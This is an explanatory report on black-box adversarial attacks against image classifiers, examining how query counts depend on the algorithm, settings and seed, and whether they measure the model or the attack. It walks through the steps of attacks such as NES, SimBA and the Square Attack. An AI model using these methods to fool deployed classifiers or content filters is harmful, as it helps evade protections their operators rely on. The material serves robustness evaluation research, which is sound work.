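# How Black-Box Attack Query Counts Depend on the Attack's Algorithm, Settings and Starting Point

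## What a query-based attack is and what its query count records

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model answers wrongly on it. The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures. Such a network labels a photograph of a panda "panda", but changing the pixel values in the right pattern, by amounts too small for a person to notice, changes the label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that deep networks have this weakness. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the perturbations as small but deliberately worst-case, so an attacker has to search for them.

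The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can use them to calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. The standard white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the image a little along the gradient, recalculates the gradient and repeats. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, so a query-based attack sends inputs to the model, called the target model, and reads its answers. Each input and its answer make one query. The query count is the number of queries used to attack one input before the attack succeeds or reaches its query limit.

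The simplest way to estimate the gradient with queries is to raise one pixel value slightly, read the model's confidence, lower the value, read again, and take the difference, repeating this for each value in the image. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a single step takes over half a million queries. Later attacks need far fewer because they change many pixels at once or start from an assumption about which changes tend to work (a prior). On Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, the attack in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) fooled 98.5% of images with a mean of 722 queries, while white-box PGD fooled 99.9% in 20 steps.

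An attacker can also avoid querying the target by building the adversarial example against their own model, called a surrogate model, and hoping that it works on the target too. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) calls methods that combine a surrogate with queries "hybrid attacks".

### What the model gives back

A score-based attack reads the model's confidence scores, usually one for every class, while a decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, reads only the predicted label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that decision-based attacks should be their own category because deployed systems rarely expose their scores. Scores shift slightly with almost every change to the image, so nearly every query shows a score-based attack whether the last change helped. The label changes only when the image crosses the boundary between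 two classes, called the decision boundary, so most queries close to the original image give a decision-based attack no new information.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how the query count depends on what the attacker can see, using one Inception v3 network and the same perturbation limit throughout. The median query count was 11,550 when the attacker could see all the scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with only the top label. These figures are not perfectly comparable, because each setting needed its own algorithm, the success rate fell from 99.2% to 90%, and the label-only figure is based on 100 images instead of 1,000.

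Researchers count queries partly because attackers pay for them. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image service that in 2018 charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, 2.7 million queries cost about $6,500. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, mention Google's limit of 1,800 requests a minute, at which 2.7 million queries would take 25 hours. They add that a service may treat many near-identical images as fraud.

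### Radius, goal and success

The perturbation radius is the largest change the attack may make to the input, measured in a stated norm. The perturbation δ has one entry per pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Its l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among its entries, max |δᵢ|. Its l2 norm is its straight-line length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, common radii are 0.05 in l-infinity and 5 in l2. Under the first, each colour value can change by up to about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. Under the second, a change spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image moves each value by about 3 steps, but the attacker can instead concentrate the change in a small patch. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 0.05 has an l2 length of about 19. Because the two radii permit different perturbations, a query count under one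 norm can't be converted into a count under the other.

An attack is either untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker needs one chosen wrong label. Moon and colleagues ran both kinds with the same algorithm, Inception v3 network and radius. The mean query count was 722 for untargeted attacks and 7,485 for targeted ones.

The success rate is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, but papers define success differently. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) separates three conditions: the label is wrong, the attack stayed within its query limit, and the perturbation stayed within the radius. It compares two score-based attacks on Inception v3. ZO-ADMM has the higher published success rate but imposed no radius, while the Square Attack reached 92.2% under one. *Back in Black* also lists PPBA as having no query limit, but the paper that introduced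 PPBA, *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020), defines success as changing the label within 2,000 queries.

### A notation for the count

All of this fits into one expression:

**Q(f, x, goal, radius; A, h, s)**

Here f is the target model, x is the image, and the goal and radius are as above, with the norm stated. After the semicolon, A is the attack algorithm, including whether it reads scores or labels. The hyperparameters h are the settings chosen before the attack runs, such as a step size, and the seed s fixes the attack's random choices. If the attack reaches its query limit L without succeeding, Q equals L and the run counts as a failure.

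The arguments before the semicolon describe a problem, and those after it describe one way of trying to solve it. When people talk about "the query count of a model", they specify f, average over x, usually state the goal and the radius, and leave out A, h and s.

The average query count seems to depend little on which images are sampled. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 29 query-based attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the averages changed little between sets, even though counts for single images varied enormously. Images far from the decision boundary took the most queries.

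Papers often leave out the other three. Mahmood and Rathbun's formula for the success rate treats every attack as deterministic, which removes s, though they acknowledge that this does not hold for all attacks. The rest of this report examines how much information is lost when A, h and s are omitted, and so whether the query count alone measures the model, measures the attack, or only gives an upper limit on the number of queries needed to break the model.

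### Counting queries and measuring distance

Score-based attacks usually start at or near the original image, which the model labels correctly, and search within a radius set by the experimenter for an image that the model mislabels. The result is a success rate and a query count.

Decision-based attacks work in the opposite direction. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that already has a wrong label, which is random noise for an untargeted attack and a picture from the chosen class for a targeted one. It then takes small random steps towards the original image and keeps only those that leave the label wrong. Since the label is wrong from the start, the attack's progress is the reduction in distance to the original, so Brendel and colleagues scored it by the median squared l2 distance it reached rather than by a query count.

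Chen and colleagues fixed the number of queries and reported the median distance at each of several budgets. These are their l2 results for an untargeted goal on one ImageNet network, ResNet-50, over 100 images:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt Attack | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

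Getting a query count from such results requires choosing a radius. If D(q) is the smallest distance the attack has reached after q queries, the query count at radius r is the smallest q for which D(q) ≤ r.

The difference in query count between HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack depends on the chosen radius r, even for the same network and runs. At r = 10, HopSkipJump brings half the images inside the radius within 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needs between 5,000 and 20,000, at least five times as many. At r = 40, both attacks do so within 1,000 queries, and the table shows no difference. At r = 2.5, HopSkipJump needs between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack has not done so by 20,000.

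The ranking of two attacks can also change with the number of queries. The Opt Attack is well ahead of the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries but behind it at 20,000.

### How the query limit enters the mean

When an attack fails, its query count only shows when the experimenter stopped it. Published limits range from 2,000 queries for PPBA to one million for the score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues. Researchers can leave failed attacks out of the average query count or include them at the limit, and the two choices can give very different averages.

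In an invented example with five images, a weaker attack fools four of them, after 100, 200, 300 and 400 queries, and never fools the fifth. A stronger attack takes the same number of queries on each of those four and also fools the fifth, after 9,000.

| Attack | Query limit | Success rate | Mean, successes only | Mean, all images | Median, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 250 | 40% | 150 | 210 | 250 |
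| Weaker | 1,000 | 80% | 250 | 400 | 300 |
| Weaker | 10,000 | 80% | 250 | 2,200 | 300 |
| Stronger | 10,000 | 100% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300 |

Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 queries doesn't make the weaker attack any more capable, but it raises its mean over all images from 400 to 2,200. The single failure accounts for 2,000 of the 2,200. Leaving failures out avoids this problem, but then the stronger attack's mean is eight times the weaker one's because it fooled an extra image. A low limit makes an attack look better on both means because it cuts off the slow successes. The median over all images is steadier, but it equals the limit once the attack fails on more than half the images.

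If an attack succeeds on a fraction p of images with a mean of m queries per success, and each failure counts as the query limit L, the mean over all images is p·m + (1 − p)·L. The PPBA paper reports both means for NES, an early score-based attack. With a limit of 2,000 queries, NES fooled ResNet-50 on 52.0% of images within an l2 radius of 5, with a mean of 1,078 queries over the successes. The formula gives 0.52 × 1,078 + 0.48 × 2,000 ≈ 1,521, which matches the paper's mean over all images.

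Which images the mean includes can also change which attack has the lower query count. In the same paper's l-infinity test on ResNet-50, a version of the Bandits attack averages 409 queries over successful attacks only, against 427 for PPBA. Over all images, it averages 648 against PPBA's 481, because it failed on 15.1% of them and PPBA failed on 3.4%.

Papers differ in whether their query averages include failed attacks. Zheng and colleagues calculate both the mean and the median over successful attacks only. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does the same in its main text, then recalculates in a supplement, counting each failure as 10,000 queries. The two conventions are easy to confuse when another paper quotes the numbers. For example, Mahmood and Rathbun's survey lists PPBA at 668 queries for the l2 test on ResNet-50,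 which is the mean over all images; the mean over successful attacks is 430.

The PPBA paper plots the success rate against the number of queries and reports the area under the curve, because a few images that need many queries can dominate a mean. The plot is useful because it shows the success rate at any budget up to the limit L. The area, however, gives the same information as the mean over all images, with each failure counted as L queries. An image fooled at query Q raises the curve by 1/n from Q to L, where n is the number of images, so it adds (L − Q)/n to the area. A failure adds zero. The total area is therefore L minus the mean. For PPBA in the l2 test, this gives 2,000 − 668 = 1,332, and the published area is 1,331.3.

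Moon and colleagues also compared attacks on only the images that the weakest attack had fooled. They tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a network that was harder to fool because its training had included adversarial examples. NES succeeded on 29.5% of the images with a mean of 2,872 queries, and their own attack succeeded on 48.0% with a mean of 1,261. On the images that NES had fooled, their attack needed a mean of 247 queries, which raised the ratio between the two means from a little over 2 to nearly 12. This is a fairer comparison of the two algorithms, but it covers only the easiest 29.5% of the images and leaves out those on which a strong attack uses most of its queries.

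## Three views of what a query count measures

Researchers take one of three views of a query count reported on its own. On the model view, a higher count means a more robust model. On the attack view, the count describes the attack. On the upper-limit view, breaking the model takes at most that many queries, and perhaps far fewer.

These three views appear in how researchers rank models and in remarks about a related measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of images a model still labels correctly under attack. Hardly anyone defends any of the views as a general theory of query counts.

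### The model view

White-box attacks fool ordinary classifiers on nearly every image, so robust accuracy at the usual radii is close to zero for most of these classifiers and can't show which is harder to fool with a black-box attack, but a query count might. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) assembled 15 attacks and 16 models and proposed plotting each model's accuracy against the number of iterations or queries the attack has used. If one model's accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations and another's after 10, they regard the first as more resistant to that attack.

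The difference matters to anyone who pays for queries or works under a rate limit. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) makes a similar theoretical point, that even when nobody can train a model that is safe from an attacker with unlimited resources, it may be possible to defend against one with a limited number of queries.

Results on individual images are some of the best evidence for the model view. Zheng and colleagues ran all their query-based attacks on one ResNet-50 and sorted the images by query count. On some images, every attack failed or needed a very large number of queries, although the attacks search in quite different ways. If the count measured only the quality of the attack, the hard images should differ from one attack to another. The images that are hard for every attack are far from the decision boundary, and that distance depends on the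 model and the image, not on the attack.

Zheng and colleagues also point out that PGD can succeed on an image where NES fails. So a high count doesn't mean that no adversarial example exists within the radius. The model view depends only on the weaker claim that some models make adversarial examples harder to find.

Zheng and colleagues rank architectures by the mean query count divided by the success rate, treating a higher ratio as a sign of a more robust model. If m is the mean over successful attacks and p is the success rate, then m/p is the number of queries per fooled image, provided a failed attack uses as many queries as an average successful one. Counting each failure as the full limit of L queries gives m + L(1 − p)/p instead.

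The ratio can be far below the true number of queries per fooled image. In a hypothetical case with a limit of 10,000 queries, the limit Zheng and colleagues used for untargeted decision-based attacks, one attack fools 90% of images and averages 900 queries when it succeeds. Another fools 50% and averages 500. Both have a ratio of 1,000, but the first uses about 2,000 queries per fooled image and the second about 10,500. The ratio is a reasonable shorthand when success rates are similar, but it understates how hard a model is to attack when many attacks fail.

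The model view allows different attacks to give different counts. Suppose one attack needs 200 queries on model X and 600 on model Y, and a weaker attack needs 2,000 and 6,000. The weaker attack's counts are ten times as high, but with either attack, Y is three times as hard to fool. The attack would then be like a unit of measurement, and models could be soundly compared as long as the same attack produced both counts.

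### The attack view

The simplest argument for the attack view is that query counts have fallen even on models that haven't changed, so the drop must come from the attacks. Zheng and colleagues compared decision-based attacks published from 2017 to 2022 on the same ResNet-50 and found that later ones generally succeeded more often and with fewer queries. Score-based attacks improved too, although most of those published before 2022 improved either success rate or query count, not both.

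Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) explain in *BOSH* that the decision boundary has many dips. A decision-based attack that makes only small local moves settles in a dip near its starting point, even if another is much closer to the original image. They conclude that the solution "cannot really reflect the robustness of the targeted model".

Xiao and colleagues are writing about the distance an attack reaches, but the same problem affects query counts. If the attack settles at a distance of 6 and the radius is 5, it will use up any query limit and record a failure. From another starting point, it might settle at 4 and record a success after a few thousand queries. Xiao and colleagues still think attacks can be useful for measuring models. They built a better search so that the result would reflect the model, so their complaint is about existing attacks.

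Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the general problem into a formula. A model's true adversarial risk L(θ), where θ stands for its weights, is its average loss when every image has the worst perturbation within the radius. An attack f finds perturbations that may not be the worst, so it measures a smaller risk L̂(θ, f). They call the gap the model's obscurity to the attack:

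**Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)**

The gap depends on both the model and the attack, and nobody can compute it exactly because nobody can compute L(θ) for a large network. It can also reverse the ranking of two defences. On CIFAR-10, the defence PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under the attacks in its original evaluation, compared with 47% for a network trained on adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues' stronger attacks brought PixelDefend below 10% but lowered the other network's accuracy only slightly.

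This example also shows that the count doesn't depend on the attack alone. The original attacks worked poorly against PixelDefend but adequately against adversarial training. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) states explicitly that an attack's strength depends on the defence, and proposes a test based on this. The researcher modifies the defended model so that it is certainly vulnerable, then runs the original attack on it. If the attack fails on this model too, its failure against the original model is no evidence of robustness.

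On the attack view, a model's query count also partly measures how hard the experimenter tried to lower it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that different settings of one attack can change its success rate by an order of magnitude, and that default settings suit the defences on which researchers developed them. Suya and colleagues overturned one published comparison by giving an older attack the same surrogate models as the newer one.

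### The upper-limit view

A low query count is stronger evidence about a model's robustness than a high one. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *New CleverHans Feature* that an attack that fools the model on an image proves the model can be fooled on that image, but if the attack fails, a different attack might still succeed. By the same reasoning, a count of 200 proves that the model can be broken on that image in 200 queries, while a count of 100,000 shows only how many queries this attack took, since another attack might take fewer.

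Goodfellow was writing about error rates, and the upper-limit view comes mostly from work on robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) gives the standard reasoning that checking every perturbation within the radius is computationally intractable, so researchers run an attack, and the accuracy that remains is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A stronger attack gives a tighter bound. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it.

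On this view, if a paper reported 99% accuracy for a defence and later work reduced it to 80%, everyone should quote 80% from then on. Likewise, a model's query count is the lowest that anyone has achieved, and any attack that needs fewer queries sets a new count.

Even a low count proves weakness only for the stated radius and goal, and only against attackers with the same information. If the attack used a surrogate trained on the target's own training data, the count is little evidence of what an attacker without such a surrogate could do. Some queries may also carry more risk for the attacker than others. As *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) notes, a query that a content filter flags as malicious can trigger blocking or human review, and the total count doesn't reflect that risk.

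Combining attacks image by image gives the best upper limit. In Goodfellow's example, there are two images and two attacks, and each attack fools the model on only one image, a different one for each attack. Reporting the better attack gives an error rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both fools the model on 100% of images. With n attacks that each fool the model on a different one of n images, the best single attack has an error rate of 1/n, while the true rate is still 100%.

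The lowest query count per image across K attacks underestimates the queries an attacker needs, because an attacker who doesn't know which attack will need the fewest queries may have to try several. The underestimate is at most a factor of K. If the best attack on an image would take m queries, an attacker who runs all K in rotation, one query at a time, will succeed within K × m queries.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, have developed this approach furthest. For each image they keep the smallest perturbation that any attack in a large pool finds, and they call the resulting curve the attack frontier. They then search for the set of attacks that comes closest to the frontier with a fixed number of queries. For perturbations measured by the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, their selection matched or beat the standard test suite,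 AutoAttack, on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. Their attacks use gradients, and they count each forward or backward pass through the network as a query, so these numbers aren't comparable with black-box counts. The frontier also depends on which attacks are in the pool, and adding a new one can lower it but never raise it.

A drawback of this caution is that upper limits don't rank models. If the lowest known counts are 500 for one model and 5,000 for another, the second may be harder to break, or researchers may have spent less time trying to break it. A high count becomes more convincing evidence that a model is hard to break as more people try seriously to lower it. Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of evidence if the attacks were designed for the particular defence.

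The same result can support all three views. Dong and colleagues found that models that add random noise to their computations generally held up better against query-based attacks. On the model view, this means the models are more robust, while on the attack view it means existing attacks work poorly with noisy answers. Carlini and colleagues had already observed that randomised models were the most common cause of failure for gradient-free attacks, but added that this might change as the attacks improved, which fits the upper-limit view.

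### The questions that separate them

Borrowing the idea of obscurity, one can split a query count into two parts:

**Q = C + E**

C is the smallest number of queries any attack would need, assuming such a minimum exists, and E is the number of extra queries this attack uses. The model view requires E to be small, or at least to grow in step with C. Under the attack view, E is most of the count and varies for reasons that have little to do with C. Under the upper-limit view, E only has to be zero or more. Six questions help decide which view is right.

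**How large is the spread between algorithms?** If good attacks differ by a factor of two on one model while models differ by a factor of fifty, the count mostly measures the model. If attacks differ much more than models do, that favours the attack view. For the upper-limit view, it matters whether the lowest count keeps falling. If it levels off while researchers keep inventing new kinds of attack, it is probably close to C.

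*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) compares attacks after choosing the best setting for each model and query budget. If black-box query counts became similar after such tuning, careless settings would explain most of the spread between attacks, and a well-tuned count could measure the model's robustness. If the counts still differed, the algorithm itself would be responsible. Tuning on the target also uses queries, so a tuned count is a fair upper limit on the queries an attacker needs only if the attacker could have found the settings elsewhere, for example on their own model.

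A prior about which perturbations work can lower the query count because it describes a real weakness in the model. If the prior lowers the counts for all models by a similar factor, it is part of a better attack, and comparisons between models remain valid. If it helps greatly on some models and hardly at all on others, the count measures how well the attack's assumptions fit the model, which is consistent with the attack view.

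Repeating an attack on the same images with new seeds would show how much of the query count is due to chance. If counts vary widely for single images but the average over 1,000 images is stable, the model view holds for averages and fails for single images. If the averages vary too, small differences between models are meaningless. The lowest count from many seeds is also a poor upper limit, because an attacker can't know in advance which seed will need the fewest queries, and the queries used in unsuccessful runs count too.

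The most direct test of the model view is whether models keep their order when the attack changes. The view is consistent with any change in the query counts, but not with frequent changes in the ranking. Dong and colleagues found that the order of two defences can change even against one attack, depending on the radius and the number of iterations, and concluded that a single configuration can't establish which defence is more robust. If the order also changes from one attack to another, the ranking depends on the attack as much as on the models.

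**Is there a minimum query count that depends only on the model?** A proven minimum would give the model view a number that doesn't depend on any attack, and would give the upper-limit view a matching lower limit. For one fixed model and one image, however, the minimum is trivial, because some attack happens to submit a working adversarial example as its first query. Głuch and Urbanke avoid this by assuming that the attacker doesn't know which data the model was trained on, so their minimum describes a learning algorithm rather than a single trained model. If no useful minimum exists for a single model, neither C nor the number of queries needed to break the model is well defined unless we specify what the attacker knows.

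## Score-based attacks on one model: NES, SimBA and Square Attack

NES (2018), SimBA (2019) and the Square Attack (2020) are score-based attacks that need very different numbers of queries on the same network. Each reduces the model's confidence scores to a single number, F(x), that falls as the model gets closer to misclassifying the image x. SimBA uses the true class's probability, and NES uses the logarithm of that probability. The Square Attack uses the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so F drops below zero exactly when the label changes. The attacks differ in which images they send to the model and how they use the scores it returns.

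### NES: estimating the gradient

NES is short for natural evolution strategies, a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. Ilyas and colleagues used it to imitate white-box PGD, with an estimate in place of the true gradient. One iteration has four steps:

1. Draw m random directions, u₁ to uₘ. Each is an array of random noise the size of the image.
2. For each direction, query the image shifted slightly along it, x + σuᵢ, and the image shifted equally far the other way, x − σuᵢ. The number σ is the probe size.
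3. Weight each direction by the difference between its two answers, and add up the results: **ĝ = (1/2σm) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ**
4. Move every pixel value by a step η against the sign of ĝ, then clip the result so that it stays within the radius and remains a valid image: **x ← clip(x − η · sign(ĝ))**

A direction's weight is large and positive if F rises steeply along it, and close to zero if F hardly changes. The sum therefore points roughly in the direction that increases F, and the attack steps the opposite way. Under an l2 radius, the step uses ĝ scaled to a fixed length instead of the signs of its entries.

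Each iteration takes 2m queries, two for each direction. Querying x once and comparing every shifted image with it would save almost half of them, but the pairs measure the slope more accurately. The curvature of F changes both outputs in a pair by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect. With 50 directions, an iteration takes 100 queries, so NES would need 2,000 queries for the 20 steps that the white-box PGD attack takes on Inception v3. The count also depends on σ and η, which a later section covers.

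### Why the estimate is expensive

Each NES step is also much less accurate than a PGD step. Suppose an attacker measures the slope of F perfectly along n random orthogonal unit vectors u₁ to uₙ. The measured slopes are proportional to the dot products uᵢ·g, where g is the true gradient scaled to length one.

These slopes contain no information about the part of g that is perpendicular to all n directions. Without any other knowledge, the best estimate is the part of g that lies within the measured directions, Σ(uᵢ·g)uᵢ. The squared cosine of the angle between this estimate and g is

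**cos² = (u₁·g)² + (u₂·g)² + … + (uₙ·g)²**

If the attacker kept adding perpendicular directions until there were as many as the image has values, d, the sum would equal the squared length of g, which is 1. The directions are random, so no term is larger on average than any other, and each of the d terms averages 1/d. With only n of them,

**average cos² = n/d**

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values. With n = 100, the average squared cosine is 100/150,528 ≈ 0.00066, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.026 and an angle of about 88.5 degrees, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient. A cosine of 0.5 would require d/4, or about 37,600, directions. At two queries per direction, that is about 75,000 queries for a single step.

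NES doesn't force its random directions to be perpendicular, but this makes little difference because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The average squared cosine becomes roughly n/(d + n + 1), which is within 0.1% of n/d in this example. The formula assumes that the attacker has no idea where the gradient is likely to point. A later section covers priors, which avoid that assumption.

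### How an attack succeeds with such a poor estimate

A step at 88.5 degrees to the gradient still goes slightly downhill. For small steps, moving a distance t in a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is c changes F about as much as moving a distance c·t along the true gradient. The cosine of 88.5 degrees is 0.026, so the step makes about 2.6% as much progress per unit of distance as a step along the true gradient.

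Over many steps, the useful parts of the steps add up because they point the same way, while the errors partly cancel because they point in unrelated directions. After 100 steps, the useful part is 100 times as long as after one step, but the combined error is only about 10 times as long, so the cosine between the total movement and the gradient rises from 0.026 to about 0.25. This assumes that the gradient hardly changes along the way, which is only roughly true.

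The radius is also large enough for a perturbation to succeed even when its direction is far from the shortest route to the decision boundary. A perturbation at the full l-infinity radius of 0.05 has an l2 length of about 19.4, much more than the distance to the boundary. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within an l2 distance of 0.84 for half of its test images after 20,000 queries, and the true distances can be no longer. If the boundary is flat, a perturbation of length 19.4 will cross it for these images as long as its cosine with the shortest route is at least 0.84/19.4 ≈ 0.043.

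This gives a rough estimate of how many directions NES needs. Let r be the l2 distance to the boundary and ε the l-infinity radius, so the longest allowed perturbation has length ε√d. The attack needs a cosine of r/(ε√d), and n directions give a cosine of √(n/d). Setting these equal, d cancels:

**n ≈ (r/ε)²**

For r = 0.84 and ε = 0.05, n is about 280. Keeping only the signs of ĝ loses about a fifth of the alignment, which raises n to about 440 directions, or 880 queries. Moon and colleagues found a median of 900 queries over the images on which NES succeeded. The match is partly luck, because they attacked a different network, real decision boundaries are curved, and 0.84 is only an upper limit on the distance.

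Under an l2 radius ρ, the number of values in the image, d, doesn't cancel, and the estimate becomes n ≈ d·(r/ρ)². At ρ = 5 and the same distance, that is about 4,200 directions, or 8,500 queries. This is too high, since NES fooled 52.0% of images on ResNet-50 within 2,000 queries in the PPBA paper's test. The estimate still explains why l2 attacks on large images tend to need more queries at the usual radii.

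An experiment by Zheng and colleagues supports the idea that image size is not the main difficulty under an l-infinity radius. They resized ImageNet images to between 32 and 400 pixels a side and attacked them within a radius of 0.03. The attacks succeeded less often on the small images, which should have been the easiest to attack if a larger d always made attacks harder. They attribute this to the boundary being further away when the attack has fewer dimensions to move in, which means a larger r in the formula.

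### SimBA: one direction at a time

SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) tests one direction at a time instead of combining its measurements into a gradient estimate. The directions come from a fixed set of perpendicular unit vectors. In the simplest version, each one changes a single pixel value. In each iteration, SimBA picks an untried direction q and queries the image after a step of size α along it. If F falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it queries the image after the same step in the opposite direction, keeps that change if F falls, and drops q if neither step helped.

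A SimBA iteration therefore takes one or two queries. F is nearly linear over a small step, so usually exactly one of the two steps lowers it. The first try is right about half the time, so SimBA averages about 1.5 queries per direction. Each query is also an attempt to fool the model, whereas NES uses its probes only to measure slopes.

The n/d result also applies to SimBA, although SimBA never calculates a gradient. After SimBA has kept T directions, its perturbation is the sum of T perpendicular steps, each pointing downhill. The steps depend on the sign of the slope along each direction but not on its size. If the directions are random, the cosine between the perturbation and the steepest downhill direction is about 0.8·√(T/d), compared with √(T/d) for an estimate that also uses the sizes.

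The perpendicular steps make the length of the perturbation easy to calculate. By Pythagoras' theorem, it is

**‖δ‖₂ = α√T**

With a step of 0.2, SimBA reaches an l2 length of 5 after keeping 625 directions, which takes about 940 queries. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2020) point out in *Square Attack* that SimBA can't undo a change that later proves unhelpful, because every new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Its success rate stops rising once the perturbations reach the radius, while the success rates of attacks that can revise earlier changes keep rising.

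### Square Attack: random patches at full strength

The Square Attack is a form of random search, a method from the 1960s that makes a random change, keeps it if the result is better and discards it otherwise. What matters is which random changes it makes. This is one iteration under an l-infinity radius ε:

1. Choose the side length of a square from a fixed schedule and place the square at a random position in the image.
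2. For each of the three colour channels, choose plus or minus at random.
3. Within the square, set every value in that channel to the original value plus ε or minus ε, depending on the sign, and clip it to the valid range.
4. Query the new image. If F is lower than the best value so far, keep the change. If F is below zero, stop.

Each iteration takes one query, because the attack stores the lowest F found so far and only needs to measure F at the new candidate. The same query shows whether the label has changed.

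On a 224 by 224 image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide, and each covers about 5% of the image. The attack halves the squares' area after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, and at four later points, until they are 3 pixels wide, so early queries test large changes and later ones refine them. The attack can also correct an earlier change by painting over it.

Almost every pixel value differs from the original by the full ε at every stage, including the start, when Andriushchenko and colleagues cover the image in vertical stripes. Using the full ε makes sense because, if F were linear in the pixel values, its minimum within the radius would have every value at plus or minus ε. Moon and colleagues found that PGD perturbations on a CIFAR-10 network mostly had this form too.

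The l2 version of Square Attack has to divide a fixed total perturbation length among the pixels, so it can't set every value to its maximum. It picks two windows at random, erases the perturbation in one and adds the freed length to the other, which keeps the total at the radius.

#### Why squares work

These image classifiers use convolutional filters, which process small square patches of the picture. For a given number of changed pixels, a square fully covers the most patches.

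Andriushchenko and colleagues tested how much the shape matters by changing it while keeping the model, radius and rest of the attack the same. They attacked 1,000 images on ResNet-50 within an l-infinity radius of 0.05. Every version succeeded on all the images that the model had originally classified correctly.

| Changed pixels | Signs | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
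| Scattered at random | Separate for each value | 100% | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour channel | 100% | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Separate for each value | 100% | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | 100% | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | 100% | 73 | 11 |

The mean query count fell by a factor of 5.5 from the first row to the last, although all five are random searches that use one query per iteration and attack the same model.

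Using one sign for the whole square helps when neighbouring pixels have gradients of the same sign. If the gradient is constant across a square of side h, changing all h² pixels the same way changes F by an amount proportional to h². If each pixel has its own random sign, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically proportional to h. For a square 50 pixels wide, the uniform patch therefore has about 50 times the effect. Real gradients are only roughly constant over small regions, so the actual advantage is smaller.

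Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that random search converges for smooth functions when each value in the square has its own sign. That version needed 153 queries on average. The proof does not cover the version with uniform squares, which needed 73. If the gradient formed a fine checkerboard, for example, a uniform 2 by 2 square would have no first-order effect on F wherever the attack placed it.

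#### Why it doesn't estimate a gradient

The Square Attack uses each query only to check whether the new image is better than the best one so far. It doesn't combine the results into a direction. A square can flip a value from minus ε to plus ε, which at a radius of 0.05 is a change of 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. The attack doesn't use the slope of F close to the original image, which may be a poor guide to the effect of such a large change.

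This is an advantage against models with gradient masking, whose gradients are misleading or close to zero even though adversarial examples exist. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier trained on l-infinity adversarial examples, allowing 10,000 queries and an l2 radius of 2.5. SimBA left the classifier with 75.8% accuracy, white-box PGD with 36.0% even after 100 random restarts, and the Square Attack with 2.4%. Against a defence that averages a network's outputs over nearby points, PGD left 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet and the Square Attack left 0.4%.

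### The counts on one network at one radius

None of the original papers tested all three attacks. The closest comparison combines NES results from the PPBA paper with SimBA and Square Attack results from Andriushchenko and colleagues. Both papers ran untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an l2 radius of 5, but they used different query limits. The means and medians cover only successful attacks.

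| Attack | Query limit | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2,000 | 52.0% | 1,078 | not reported |
| SimBA | 10,000 | 87.3% | 582 | 467 |
| Square Attack | 10,000 | 99.3% | 616 | 170 |

SimBA has the lowest mean query count, and NES's mean is 1.9 times as high. But SimBA failed on 12.7% of images, and the Square Attack's mean includes many of these hard cases. On the images where SimBA, the Square Attack and a third attack all succeeded, SimBA averaged 563 queries and the Square Attack 287.

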